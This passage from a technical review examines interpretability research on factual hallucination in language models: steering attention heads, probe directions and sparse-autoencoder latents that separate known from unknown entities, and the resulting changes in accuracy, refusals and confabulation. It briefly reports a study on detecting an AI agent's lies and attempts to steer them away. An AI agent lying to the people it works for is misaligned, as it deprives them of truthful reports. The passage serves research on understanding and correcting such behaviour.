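Li and colleagues also shifted the chosen heads along random directions, which had little effect, so the gain depends on the direction. But ITI barely changed LLaMA-7B's multiple-choice accuracy (MC1), which rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model assigns the best true answer a higher probability than every false one. ITI changed what the model wrote much more than how it ranked the supplied answers.

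### What shifting a head can show

ITI's results support the claim that shifting these heads changes answers. The experiment does not test whether the heads produce false answers when nobody interferes with them.

The reason lies in how the shift reaches the rest of the model. A head's output passes through a fixed matrix, W_O, before it enters the residual stream. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, whose method uses the same kind of shift, point out that each head therefore contributes a fixed vector:

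change in the stream = α·σ·W_O·θ

This vector is the same at every token, regardless of where the head attends. Researchers could add it directly to the residual stream, without changing the head's output, and get exactly the same answers. The head only determines which vector they add and at which layer. So a successful shift is evidence that later parts of the model respond to the vector, but the head's own output may normally vary too little to affect them.

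Researchers could test the second claim by ablating the heads and comparing the number of errors with a random control, or by patching in the heads' outputs from a run that gave the right answer. Li and colleagues did neither, and they make no claims about mechanism. They also trained their probes on answers supplied by the benchmark rather than on the model's own mistakes.

### Probe accuracy compared with random choice

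If heads with accurate probes are also good places to intervene, intervening on them should work better than intervening on random heads. The original study compared several ways of choosing heads, but not random choice. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024) made that comparison in *LoFiT*, using a modified form of ITI in which the added vectors are trained on examples of true and false answers instead of computed from averages. They trained vectors for random heads, for the heads ITI would choose, and for heads chosen by their own method, LoFiT, which first learns scaling factors for the outputs of all heads and then keeps the heads with the largest factors. Each selection contained about 3% of the model's heads. The table gives MC1 accuracy on TruthfulQA in percent.

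| Model | Unmodified | Original ITI | Trained vectors, random heads | Trained vectors, ITI's heads | Trained vectors, LoFiT's heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 29.7 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 33.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 32.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

ITI's heads did better than random heads in all three models, but the advantage was large only in Llama 2-7B. In the other two, random heads provided more than 90% of the improvement that ITI's heads did. Training the vectors mattered far more than choosing the heads, and original ITI lowered Gemma's accuracy. Training may be able to find a useful vector for almost any head. If so, this comparison understates how much the choice of heads matters when the vectors are simple averages.

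The evidence for choosing heads that predict truthfulness is even weaker when the steering vectors are untrained. *ChainSearch* (2026) describes steering a model towards correct reasoning on a synthetic task, with 512 test problems per setting. Steering the heads whose outputs best separated correct from incorrect reasoning had no consistent advantage over steering random heads. Reversing the steering direction made no consistent difference either, so the vectors may not have represented correctness in a form the model used.

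The readable information may also be spread over many heads rather than concentrated in a few. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports how much information each of a model's 960 heads carried about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The best 48 heads held 15.8% of the total signal, about three times their share under an even spread, and it took 526 heads to reach 80%. These figures measure only prediction, so a signal that many heads carry could still affect the output mainly through a few of them.

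### Choosing heads by their effect on the output

Dutta and colleagues looked for such heads in models solving maths problems. They computed a direction for each head from its outputs on questions the model went on to answer correctly and incorrectly. They then estimated how much a shift along this direction would favour first tokens that tend to begin correct answers:

score = u · (σ·W_O·θ), with u = Wᵀ·Δp

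Here Δp is the difference between the first-token frequencies of right and wrong answers, and Wᵀ is the transpose of the unembedding matrix, which maps this difference to a direction in the residual stream. The score measures only the direct effect, so Dutta and colleagues compared heads within a narrow band of layers near the end of the model. They then steered the eight heads with the highest scores.

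The COMPASS method raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and maths benchmark, while ITI lowered it in eight. On a set of 500 competition problems, for example, ITI reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 42.4% to 23.6%. The two methods differ in more than the choice of heads, so a comparison within COMPASS is more informative. In a separate run on the same problems, the model scored 40.8% without steering and 45.0% when the chosen heads were steered. Steering eight random heads from the same layers, each along its own correctness direction, gave 41.1%, and steering the chosen heads in a random direction gave 39.7%.

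*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports a similar advantage when a model must choose between two conflicting instructions. Steering heads chosen by their direct effect on the logits worked better than steering a random half of all heads in every setting. Steering only the heads this method rejected worked worse than steering the random half. Both studies suggest that a head's estimated effect is a better guide to where steering will work than its probe's accuracy, though neither study concerns factual hallucination.

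Even when steering the chosen heads corrects mistakes, those heads may not have caused them. In the maths experiments, right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. The prompt asked for a direct answer, but the steered model wrote a short derivation first. On grade-school problems, the average length of Llama's answers rose from 93 to 143 tokens. Steering thus seems to have corrected errors by making the model work through the problem, which could help even if the errors came from elsewhere in the model.

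### ITI outside TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues tested their LLaMA-7B directions on other benchmarks and found modest gains on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on multiple-choice versions of TriviaQA and Natural Questions. But choosing between supplied answers is easier than recalling one. Gema and colleagues, who used ITI as a baseline for DeCoRe, had models write their own answers. They used published versions of two Llama 3 models with the ITI shifts already built into the weights. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three rows give accuracy on factual questions without a document.

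| Measure | 8B | 8B with ITI | 70B | 70B with ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 39.4 | 43.7 | 49.6 | 49.0 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful written answers | 80.7 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 82.5 |
| TruthfulQA, "I have no comment" | 43.9 | 25.5 | 53.1 | 37.9 |
| TriviaQA | 56.6 | 48.4 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| PopQA | 26.6 | 15.6 | 40.6 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open | 29.0 | 22.1 | 40.1 | 38.6 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on TruthfulQA but became much worse at recalling facts. Its largest loss was on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects, where it gave about two fifths fewer correct answers. The 70-billion-parameter model lost little on the recall tests, but it gained nothing on MC1, and its written answers to TruthfulQA became less truthful.

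### A truthfulness mechanism, caution or damage

If ITI strengthened a general truthfulness mechanism, it should not make a model worse at answering trivia questions. The 8B results therefore count against this explanation, but ITI could still strengthen a narrower mechanism that helps the model resist popular misconceptions.

A shift towards caution would fit the original results for LLaMA-7B, whose answers became more truthful and less informative. It does not fit the results for Llama 3, because both the 8B and 70B models abstained less often on TruthfulQA after the intervention. The share of untruthful answers fell from 19.3% to 12.5% for the 8B model and rose from 11.3% to 17.5% for the 70B model. Caution could still explain some of the drop in correct answers on the recall tests, where Gema and colleagues did not count abstentions.

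The directions may also capture the style of TruthfulQA. They come from its true and false answers, and researchers usually test them on other questions from the same benchmark. If its true answers contain more denials than its false ones, a vector that makes denials more likely would raise the score without making the model better informed. Gao and colleagues found a comparable effect when they extended their answer-letter experiment to ITI-style steering, choosing heads by probe accuracy and then reassigning the letters. The shifts again followed the old letters more than the intended meanings, so a direction from an accurate head can encode the format of the training examples.

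There is also good evidence of general damage in the 8B model. The share of prompts on which it followed all instructions fell from 70.2% to 52.3%, and the factual consistency score of its news summaries fell from 47.6 to 34.4. Its accuracy on questions that required combining several supplied documents, answered with written reasoning, fell from 69.8% to 38.3%.

Damaging a model can even raise its TruthfulQA score. When Gema and colleagues masked 50 retrieval heads in the same model, its MC2 score, the share of probability it gives to true answers over false ones, rose from 55.7% to 61.3%. ITI raised it to 62.8%. Masking thus produced most of the MC2 gain that ITI did, although it slightly lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, from 56.6% to 54.3%. One possible reason for the gain is that the false answers are familiar misconceptions, and a model with weaker access to common phrases may assign them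 less probability. Masking 50 random heads raised MC2 to an average of only 56.7% and lowered MC1.

A benchmark-specific shift combined with broad damage explains the 8B model's results better than a general truthfulness mechanism does. Gema and colleagues did not test random directions of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the damage comes from the chosen directions. A weaker shift might have preserved more of the model's recall.

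### Later variants and their transfer

*REAL* (2025) describes two later methods that replace ITI's fixed directions. TruthFlow generates a vector suited to the context, and SpARE uses sparse autoencoders to find directions that mix fewer features. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) also scores heads, but it computes the scores in a base model and reuses them in models derived from it. For example, it applies scores from the language model Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.5, which also processes images. Its comparison with ITI in a text-only model again uses TruthfulQA, so it cannot show whether the method avoids ITI's losses on other factual questions.

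Some variants transfer beyond their training data. Yin and colleagues report that LoFiT generalises better to other domains than competing fine-tuning methods. Dutta and colleagues reused the heads, directions and strengths from one maths benchmark on another without changing them. On altered versions of grade-school problems, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 71.1% in Llama and from 65.6% to 80.4% in Qwen3-4B. On harder competition problems, Qwen improved from 35.4% to 49.1%, but Llama only from 21.5% to 22.7%. Writing out the steps helps with maths problems like these, but a model cannot work out a person's birthday if it never learned it.

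Cai, Hu and colleagues found steering unreliable across a wider range of tasks in *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark covering instruction following, reasoning, tool use and safety. All three models they tested followed instructions more successfully with prompting alone than with any of the steering methods. Prompting also worked better for completing tasks after a follow-up message.

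## Directions found by probes: readable, and sometimes steerable

Every later layer reads the residual stream, so researchers often steer with a single direction in the stream instead of intervening on individual heads. They usually compute this direction from the same activations they use to train a probe. The two common ways of computing it can produce directions that classify equally well but differ greatly in how much they change the output.

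### Two directions from the same data

The difference of means, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, points from a model's average activation on false statements (μ₀) to its average activation on true ones (μ₁). The other direction, w, is the weight vector of a logistic regression trained to separate the two groups of activations.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two can diverge. If the activations also vary with something unrelated to truth, such as topic, and this variation partly overlaps with δ, the regression tilts w so that the topic interferes less. They prove that if both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries vary together within a group, then

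w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

In a simplified example, the stream has only two entries and δ = (2, 0), so truth changes only the first. The topic raises or lowers both entries together, and with a little noise added, each entry has a variance of 1.1 and their covariance is 1. Then w is proportional to (1.1, −1), which is 42° away from δ. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels most of the topic's effect, which makes w a good detector. But adding w to the stream also lowers the second entry, which truth doesn't affect.

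Which direction steers better depends on how later layers read the stream. At equal length, w has the larger effect if they cancel the topic as the regression does, and δ has the larger effect if they read only the first entry. A probe's accuracy doesn't show which of these the later layers do.

In practice, the two directions are sometimes almost the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 between them for compassion in two models. For honesty, the average was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlapped more.

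The regression is often the better detector. On the right and wrong texts that Lee and colleagues used, it had an AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.834 for δ alone. When they removed δ from the activations, the detection AUROC fell to 0.499. Removing δ gives the two groups the same mean, and by a theorem that Marks and Tegmark cite, the best linear predictor is then a constant. The same drop would occur with any two groups, whatever the later layers use, so it isn't evidence that the model depends on δ.

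### Changing the model's verdict on a statement

Marks and Tegmark compared the causal effects of the two directions in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. They computed the directions from statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labelled examples and a new statement, followed by "This statement is:". They added or subtracted each direction at the end of the new statement, where patching had influenced the verdict in an earlier experiment.

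They measured the effect with the same kind of ratio as in activation patching, using the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" instead of a logit difference. An effect of 0 means steering changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

| Source and type of direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
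|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations, regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model the difference-of-means direction had about two to six times the effect of the regression direction. In the 70B model the gap was much smaller, and the regression direction was slightly better at shifting the model's judgments from true to false.

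Part of the gap may come from the length of the vectors. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score on its own probe as the average true statement. For the regression, this gives the projection of δ onto w, which is shorter than δ. In the two-entry example its length is 1.5 instead of 2, and the difference would be greater if the angle between δ and w were larger. Comparing vectors of equal length would separate the effect of direction from that of length. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that a classifier can find roughly the right direction but the wrong scale.

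It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on truth rather than likelihood. A direction computed as the difference of means between texts with likely and unlikely last words had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, although the texts were not selected for truth. Truth and likelihood correlate at 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so the "truth" directions may partly change how plausible a statement appears. But most of them had larger effects than the likelihood direction.

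These results are good evidence that the models use such directions when they judge a supplied statement. They don't show that the same directions influence what a model writes when it answers a question itself.

The difference of means does not always steer well either. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports that steering with the directions that best detected an AI agent's lies, including a difference of means, did not reduce the lies, while steering with another direction did. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relation between the size of the difference and the quality of steering across 50 behaviours (R² = 0.002). Consistency may matter more than size, since Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed the same way. Even so, steering moved 29 to 43% of their test examples in the wrong direction.

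### Seven models and no corrected answers

Roy and colleagues also used a difference of means when they tried and failed to correct trivia answers, so regression weights cannot explain their failure. They first compressed the activations with principal component analysis, keeping the components that accounted for 95% of the variance, and then mapped the difference back to the residual stream. They added it once, just before the first token of the answer, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried strengths of 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in either direction.

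The seven models gave roughly 2,500 wrong answers to the TriviaQA questions, and steering corrected none of them at any strength. Steering the final layer instead, or sampling tokens at random rather than always taking the most likely one, didn't correct any either.

Six of the seven were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and five had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest models answered so few questions correctly that their average for right answers came from only about 50 to 65 examples, which makes the direction imprecise. The test also required the exact reference answer, and steering cannot supply a fact that the model lacks. *FactCheckmate* (2024) rejected exact match as a measure of similar interventions because it missed partial corrections. Roy and colleagues also did not test random directions for comparison.

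An exact zero is still surprising, because changing the wording of many answers should occasionally produce a right one by luck, as should random sampling. In Basu and colleagues' experiment, even a random direction corrected 7 of 79 missed hazards. Roy and colleagues do not report how many answers changed, so their intervention may have had little effect on the output.

Missing knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) also used TriviaQA, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. It separated questions that a model answered correctly in all six attempts, but wrongly after a change of prompt, from questions the model got wrong in all six. Steering 48 attention heads with differences of means corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, and 5 to 7% of those on questions it had always got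 wrong. Steering therefore worked much better when the model seemed to have the knowledge, but it also corrected some errors when the knowledge seemed to be missing. The comparison has no random control, so some of the corrections may have come from disrupting the effect of the changed prompt.

### A shift in multiple-choice answers

Lee and colleagues found that steering changed accuracy in a pilot with one model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took the difference between the mean layer-18 activations for right and wrong answers in TruthfulQA, scaled it to length 1 and added multiples of it to the residual stream. Multiple-choice accuracy (MC1) varied by 5.8 percentage points across the range of strengths, rising when they steered away from wrong answers and falling when they steered towards them. At a strength of 2, accuracy was higher than with any of ten random directions, and at −2 it was lower than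 with any of them.

The random directions gave accuracies between 32.1% and 34.2%, with no systematic trend. The regression was the better detector, but its direction also showed no steady trend, with accuracies between 32.5% and 33.0%. This agrees with Marks and Tegmark's result for the 13B model.

However, the sign of the effect needs checking. Lee and colleagues define δ as pointing from right to wrong texts and give the intervention as h + αδ, so a positive α should steer towards the wrong texts, but they describe it as steering away from them. The formula probably contains a sign error. If it is correct as printed, steering towards the wrong texts made the model more accurate, which would be expected if the feature were protective.

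The result may also hold only for supplied answers. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the difference of means from supplied texts was nearly perpendicular to the one from the model's own answers, with a cosine similarity of −0.095. The direction that changed the multiple-choice results is therefore unlikely to be the one that marks the model's own mistakes. The direction also varied by dataset. Directions from two halves of TruthfulQA had an average similarity of 0.85, while those from different datasets averaged only 0.12.

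### Fewer unsupported claims, but more repetition

*A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) studies contextual hallucination with an "observer" model, which reads a document and a continuation that another model wrote. A linear probe on the observer's residual stream predicts whether the document supports the continuation. The probe reached an F1 of 0.99 on news summaries into which a GPT-4.1 model had inserted false details, and 0.75 on short stories with a contradictory ending, such as a bald man going for a haircut.

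To test for a causal effect, they trained such a probe on Gemma-2-2B and used its regression weights, scaled to length 1, as a steering vector in the same model. They added the vector once, in layer 10, as the model began to summarise a news article, and generated 128 summaries at each strength. GPT-4.1 judged that 86% of the summaries contained unsupported claims at a strength of +60, compared with 35% at −60. However, at −60 the repetition rate rose from below 5% to 84%.

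If the repetition rate is the share of summaries with repeated phrases, at most 16% of the summaries at −60 and at most 14% at +60 were free of both faults. Steering against the hallucination direction may therefore have produced few additional usable summaries.

The probe may explain the repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues ran a version of it built for Gemma-2-9B on a million stretches of ordinary text, passages that repeated earlier text scored lowest. The direction may partly separate new text from repeated text. A model that keeps repeating itself has fewer chances to invent details, but it isn't using the article any better.

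Repetition cannot explain the increase in unsupported claims at +60, but general disruption could. The study did not test random vectors of the same length, so it cannot rule this out.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Direction | Site | Strength | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark | both | end of the statement | average false to average true | "TRUE" or "FALSE" label: large changes | likelihood direction |
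| Roy and colleagues | difference of means | one layer, once before the answer | ±1 to ±3 standard deviations | wrong answer becomes right: never | none |
| Lee and colleagues | both | layer 18 | multiples of a unit vector, including ±2 | choice of supplied answer: 5.8 points | ten random directions |
| O'Neill and colleagues | regression | layer 10, once at the start | −60 to +60 times a unit vector | unsupported summaries: 35 to 86% | none |

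The studies differ most obviously in the outcome they measured. A model can change a label or its choice between supplied answers without recalling anything, and it can make fewer unsupported claims by writing less that is new. Only Roy and colleagues required the model to produce a missing answer. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that a model's preference for the right answer poorly predicted whether it would write that answer. They also found that steering worked better with vectors computed from activations before the answer than from those after it, which is another reason to be cautious about directions computed from finished texts.

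Where the model is changed could matter too. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) took eight prompts that Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and copied the whole residual stream at one layer and position from a correct run into an incorrect one. At the best of 28 layers, this corrected 33.3% of 24 trials, compared with 12.5% when the activation came from a correct answer to a different prompt. The average over all layers was 16.0%. If copying the whole activation rarely works, adding one direction at the same site may be unlikely to work.

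Akarlar concludes that correction requires intervention over several tokens, but the evidence for this is weak. Patching layer 20 at the first step corrected 12.5% of trials in one test and 29.2% in another, so the apparent gain from longer patches could be noise. Patching from wrong runs into right ones caused errors in up to 87.5% of trials. But the random controls covered only corrections, so general damage might explain much of why errors were easier to cause than to correct.

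A single experiment could separate these explanations, using one instruction-tuned model and its own wrong answers, sorted by whether the model gives the right answer under other prompts. Researchers would compute both directions from activations just before the answer, using a separate set of training questions, and compare them with many random directions of equal length. They would add each vector either once or at every generated token, and count corrections, abstentions, new wrong answers and right answers turned wrong. They would also measure multiple-choice accuracy on the same questions and, for comparison, copy whole activations from runs that gave right answers.

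If steering changes the multiple-choice results but not the written answers, the disagreement comes mostly from measuring different outcomes. If it corrects answers only when applied at every token, Roy and colleagues' single-site intervention was too limited. If it works only on questions the model can answer under other prompts, missing knowledge was the main obstacle. If neither direction does better than random directions on those questions, but copying whole activations does correct the answers, the directions probably accompany the errors without causing them.

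## Latents that recognise known and unknown entities

A direction computed from right and wrong answers can mix topic, style and familiarity. Sparse autoencoders offer narrower candidate features. Ferrando and colleagues used them to study questions about entities on which the model has little or no information, one likely source of factual hallucination.

### Finding the latents

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Gemma 2 2B and 9B then completed sentences about their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. These labels are approximate, because a model can correctly guess the country of an unfamiliar city, or get a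 film's tested attributes wrong despite having learned other facts about it.

They then recorded which SAE latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

where f is the share of entities in each group on which the latent is active. The score for known entities is the same difference with the sign reversed. If a latent is active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, its score is 0.75. As an on/off detector of unknown players, it would have an AUROC of (1 + 0.75)/2, or 0.875.

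To find general latents, Ferrando and colleagues took each latent's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the latent with the highest minimum. A latent that scores 0.9 on players but 0.1 on songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four types. They also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens. This gave one "known entity" latent and one "unknown entity" latent per model. In Gemma 2 2B, the first is active on "Michael Jordan" and the second on "Michael Joordan". Separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

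The latents also distinguished new material, though imperfectly. Of 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown latent was active on 53% in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, while the known latent was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively.

A simpler explanation is that the latents respond to how predictable a name's tokens are. Ferrando and colleagues argue against this because the correlation between a latent's activation and the token's probability was at most 0.067. But a rarely active latent cannot have a large correlation with token probability. If an on/off latent is active on 0.5% of tokens, the correlation is only about 0.07 even when those tokens are one standard deviation less probable than the rest. Predictability may therefore still explain part of what the latents detect.

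### Steering a chat model towards refusal

The SAEs were trained on the base models, but the main interventions were on the chat versions, which Google had trained to abstain when they lack information. Ferrando and colleagues call these abstentions "knowledge refusals". They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals under several conditions.

In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown latent's direction brought refusals to nearly 100% for every type of entity. Adding the known latent's direction lowered refusals slightly, and projecting the unknown direction out of the model's weights lowered them sharply. As a control for steering, the researchers added ten random latents at the same layer and strength, but they had no matching control for the projection.

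The unknown latent's direction is therefore sufficient for refusal in this model, and much of the model's ordinary refusal depends on it, as expected of a protective feature. The count covers only refusals, so it doesn't show how many of the extra answers after the projection were false. Most probably were, since the model had previously got every tested attribute of these entities wrong.

Steering towards refusal was strong, at about twice the norm of the residual stream, but its effect did not increase steadily with strength. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player it had no information about. At a strength of 200, it said it had no access to this information. At 500, which is within the range used in the experiment, it invented something else, calling Barnhorst a professional soccer player although the dataset contains only basketball players.

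The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the unknown latent increased refusals and removing it lowered them, but the known latent did not reduce them. The evidence that recognition suppresses refusal is therefore weaker than the evidence that the unknown latent promotes it.

### How the latents affect recall

In Gemma 2, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads attend to that token and move attributes of the entity to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of these later heads in the 2B model promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another promotes "NBA" and "basketball". Both heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones.

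Ferrando and colleagues found that adding the unknown latent's direction at the end of a known name reduced this attention, and adding the known latent's direction to an unknown name increased it. They compared each latent with ten random ones over 100 prompts. The known latent increased average attention significantly more than the random latent in all ten comparisons in both Gemma models and in seven of ten in Llama. The unknown latent reduced it significantly more in nine comparisons in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but in only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-ranked unknown latent did so in nine.

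This suggests that an unfamiliar name activates the unknown latent, later heads then attend less to the name, and fewer attributes reach the position where the model answers. But weaker recall does not explain why the model writes a refusal instead of a guess. The attention tests also used incomplete sentences and much weaker steering than the refusal tests. To test whether the latent affects refusals through attention, researchers could steer with it while holding these heads' attention fixed.

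The latents also slightly affected the models' answers about their own knowledge. Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even for unknown entities. Adding the known latent's direction strengthened that preference, and adding the unknown latent's direction to known names weakened it.

### The latents that predict wrong answers

The latent that best predicted errors in this study came from a different model, Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the previous Gemma generation. To find it, Ferrando and colleagues removed all refusals and compared the model's right and wrong answers. They measured activations at the last token before the answer instead of at the entity's name, and ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between the two groups. The best latent in layer 13 had an AUROC of 0.732.

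In ordinary text, the error detector is active in statements such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. It also raises the logits of tokens associated with the unknown, so it might promote abstention. However, neither the main experiments nor the appendices include an intervention on it, so the refusal results can't show that it has a causal role.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) intervened on latents that predict errors, using eight multiple-choice datasets and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. Classifiers using latents at the last prompt token separated wrong from right answers with an average AUROC of 0.715. Many of the latents tracked the answer letter, the prompt template or the wording of the question. After discarding those most strongly linked to these artefacts, the researchers selected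 55 latents by their estimated direct effect on the answer and by other criteria.

The researchers changed one latent at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or raising it. Changing a selected latent throughout the question or the answer options moved the margin between the right answer and the strongest wrong one by 0.187 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for random active latents. Changing the selected latents also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, 0.189% against 0.058%. But in 41,280 interventions, 35 wrong answers became right and 36 right answers became wrong, so changing the latents had some influence on the choice of answer but did not tend to improve it overall.

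Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted HalluSAE, an earlier detector built on SAE latents. Its latents moved the margin by 1.76 logits, over seven times as much as random latents at the same position, but did not correct detectably more answers. Of the latents its classifier used, 95.5% failed the artefact check in every setting. A latent can therefore predict errors and strongly affect the logits because it responds to the question's format.

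### The "can't answer" circuit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed a fuller account of how recognition and refusal interact in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split the model's activity on individual prompts into features similar to SAE latents and estimated how strongly each feature raised or lowered the activation of others.

In their account, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when the prompt is formatted as a conversation with an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. Features for known entities and known answers inhibit it, which allows the model to answer. A question about Michael Jordan's sport activates the inhibiting features, so the model replies "Basketball". The same question about the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate them strongly enough, so the model apologises and says it has no record of such a person.

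A hallucination can occur when the inhibiting features are active but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. The Anthropic researchers tested this explanation by changing groups of features.

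| Question | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | known-answer and known-entity features raised | a seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | known-answer features suppressed | sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | unfamiliar-name features raised | no refusal |
| A paper by Josh Batson, a less familiar researcher | known-answer features raised | an invented answer instead of a refusal |
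| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | known-answer and known-entity features suppressed | eventually a refusal |

The Karpathy test is especially informative because it starts from a mistake the model made without interference. Suppressing the features prevented the error, as one would expect if they mediated it. The first and fourth tests show only that raising such features can cause the model to invent information.

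This evidence comes from a few individual prompts, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations begin this way. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, and raising the unfamiliar-name features did not produce the expected refusal. The Anthropic researchers take such results as signs that they had found only part of the mechanism. Other components may inhibit the "can't answer" features when the name is as familiar as Michael Jordan's.

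### Replication in Qwen3.6-27B

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained for reasoning. The best one, in layer 31, separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). A logistic regression probe on the residual stream after layer 32 reached 0.887 (0.823 to 0.941), and a difference-of-means probe reached 0.859. Vicentino found no statistically significant difference between the latent and the probes. The latent may be easier to interpret, but there is no sign that it is a better detector. These figures measure how well each method recognises known entities, not how well it predicts wrong answers.

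In the larger model, steering with one latent did not affect whether the model refused in the right cases. The refusal result from Gemma 2 2B did not replicate, although latents still distinguished known from unknown entities. Several latents may jointly control refusal in the larger model, or later components may compensate when one latent is changed.

Vicentino then ablated 200 latents together, about 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. The effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of ablating random groups of 200. The ablation appeared to work by this measure, but it made answers about known entities less accurate, as judged by a Claude model. Wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, right answers fell from 8% to 0%, and answers that were neither fell from 30% to 23%.

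Vicentino concludes that the latents belong to a circuit that induces hallucination. But ablating them may have removed information about the entities themselves, which the model needs to answer. Random latents would seldom carry that information, so the fact that ablating them had a smaller effect does not show which explanation is right. A better control would be to ablate latents that identify particular entities but carry little information about whether the model knows them.

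The model's starting accuracy is also a problem. It answered only 8% of questions about "known" entities correctly, so either the label did not guarantee that the model knew the requested facts or the grading was very strict. Although the experiment is good evidence that this ablation makes the model worse, it is weak evidence about what caused the 62% of answers that were wrong before the ablation.

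### A direction between invention and admitting ignorance

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) asked Llama 3 8B Instruct open questions about real and invented entities in eight categories, including proteins, airports, laws and celebrities. Confabulation here means inventing facts about an unknown entity. For example, the model listed headaches and numbness as early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", which does not exist.

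Their direction comes from sparse principal component analysis of layer 14 activations and is not an SAE latent. This method finds the main patterns of variation while using few entries of each activation vector. They averaged the results for each group of questions, mapped the averages back to the original space and took the difference. A classifier using such a projection from celebrity questions distinguished real from invented entities in the other categories with 95.8% accuracy. One trained on medical questions reached 51.2%, close to chance.

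The direction seems to depend on more than whether a name is familiar. When the researchers built a new direction from questions that need no facts about the entity, such as "What is the last letter of Marie Curie?", it hardly distinguished the original groups. The original direction may therefore reflect how the model prepares to answer a factual question.

Ardoin and colleagues then used the direction found with celebrities to steer the model on all the other categories. Steering away from confabulation made the model admit ignorance about invented entities more often, while its answers about real ones stayed mostly unchanged at moderate strengths. At extreme strengths, the model failed to recall facts about real entities. As steering toward confabulation grew stronger, confabulation first rose and then fell, possibly because the steering had begun to disrupt the text.

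An automatic judge that agreed with human annotators 95% of the time classified each reply as inventing something or admitting ignorance. The result is therefore that fewer replies invented something and more admitted ignorance. The small effect on real entities is still encouraging because it suggests that a model can abstain more on unfamiliar subjects without refusing everything.

### Latents that recover right answers

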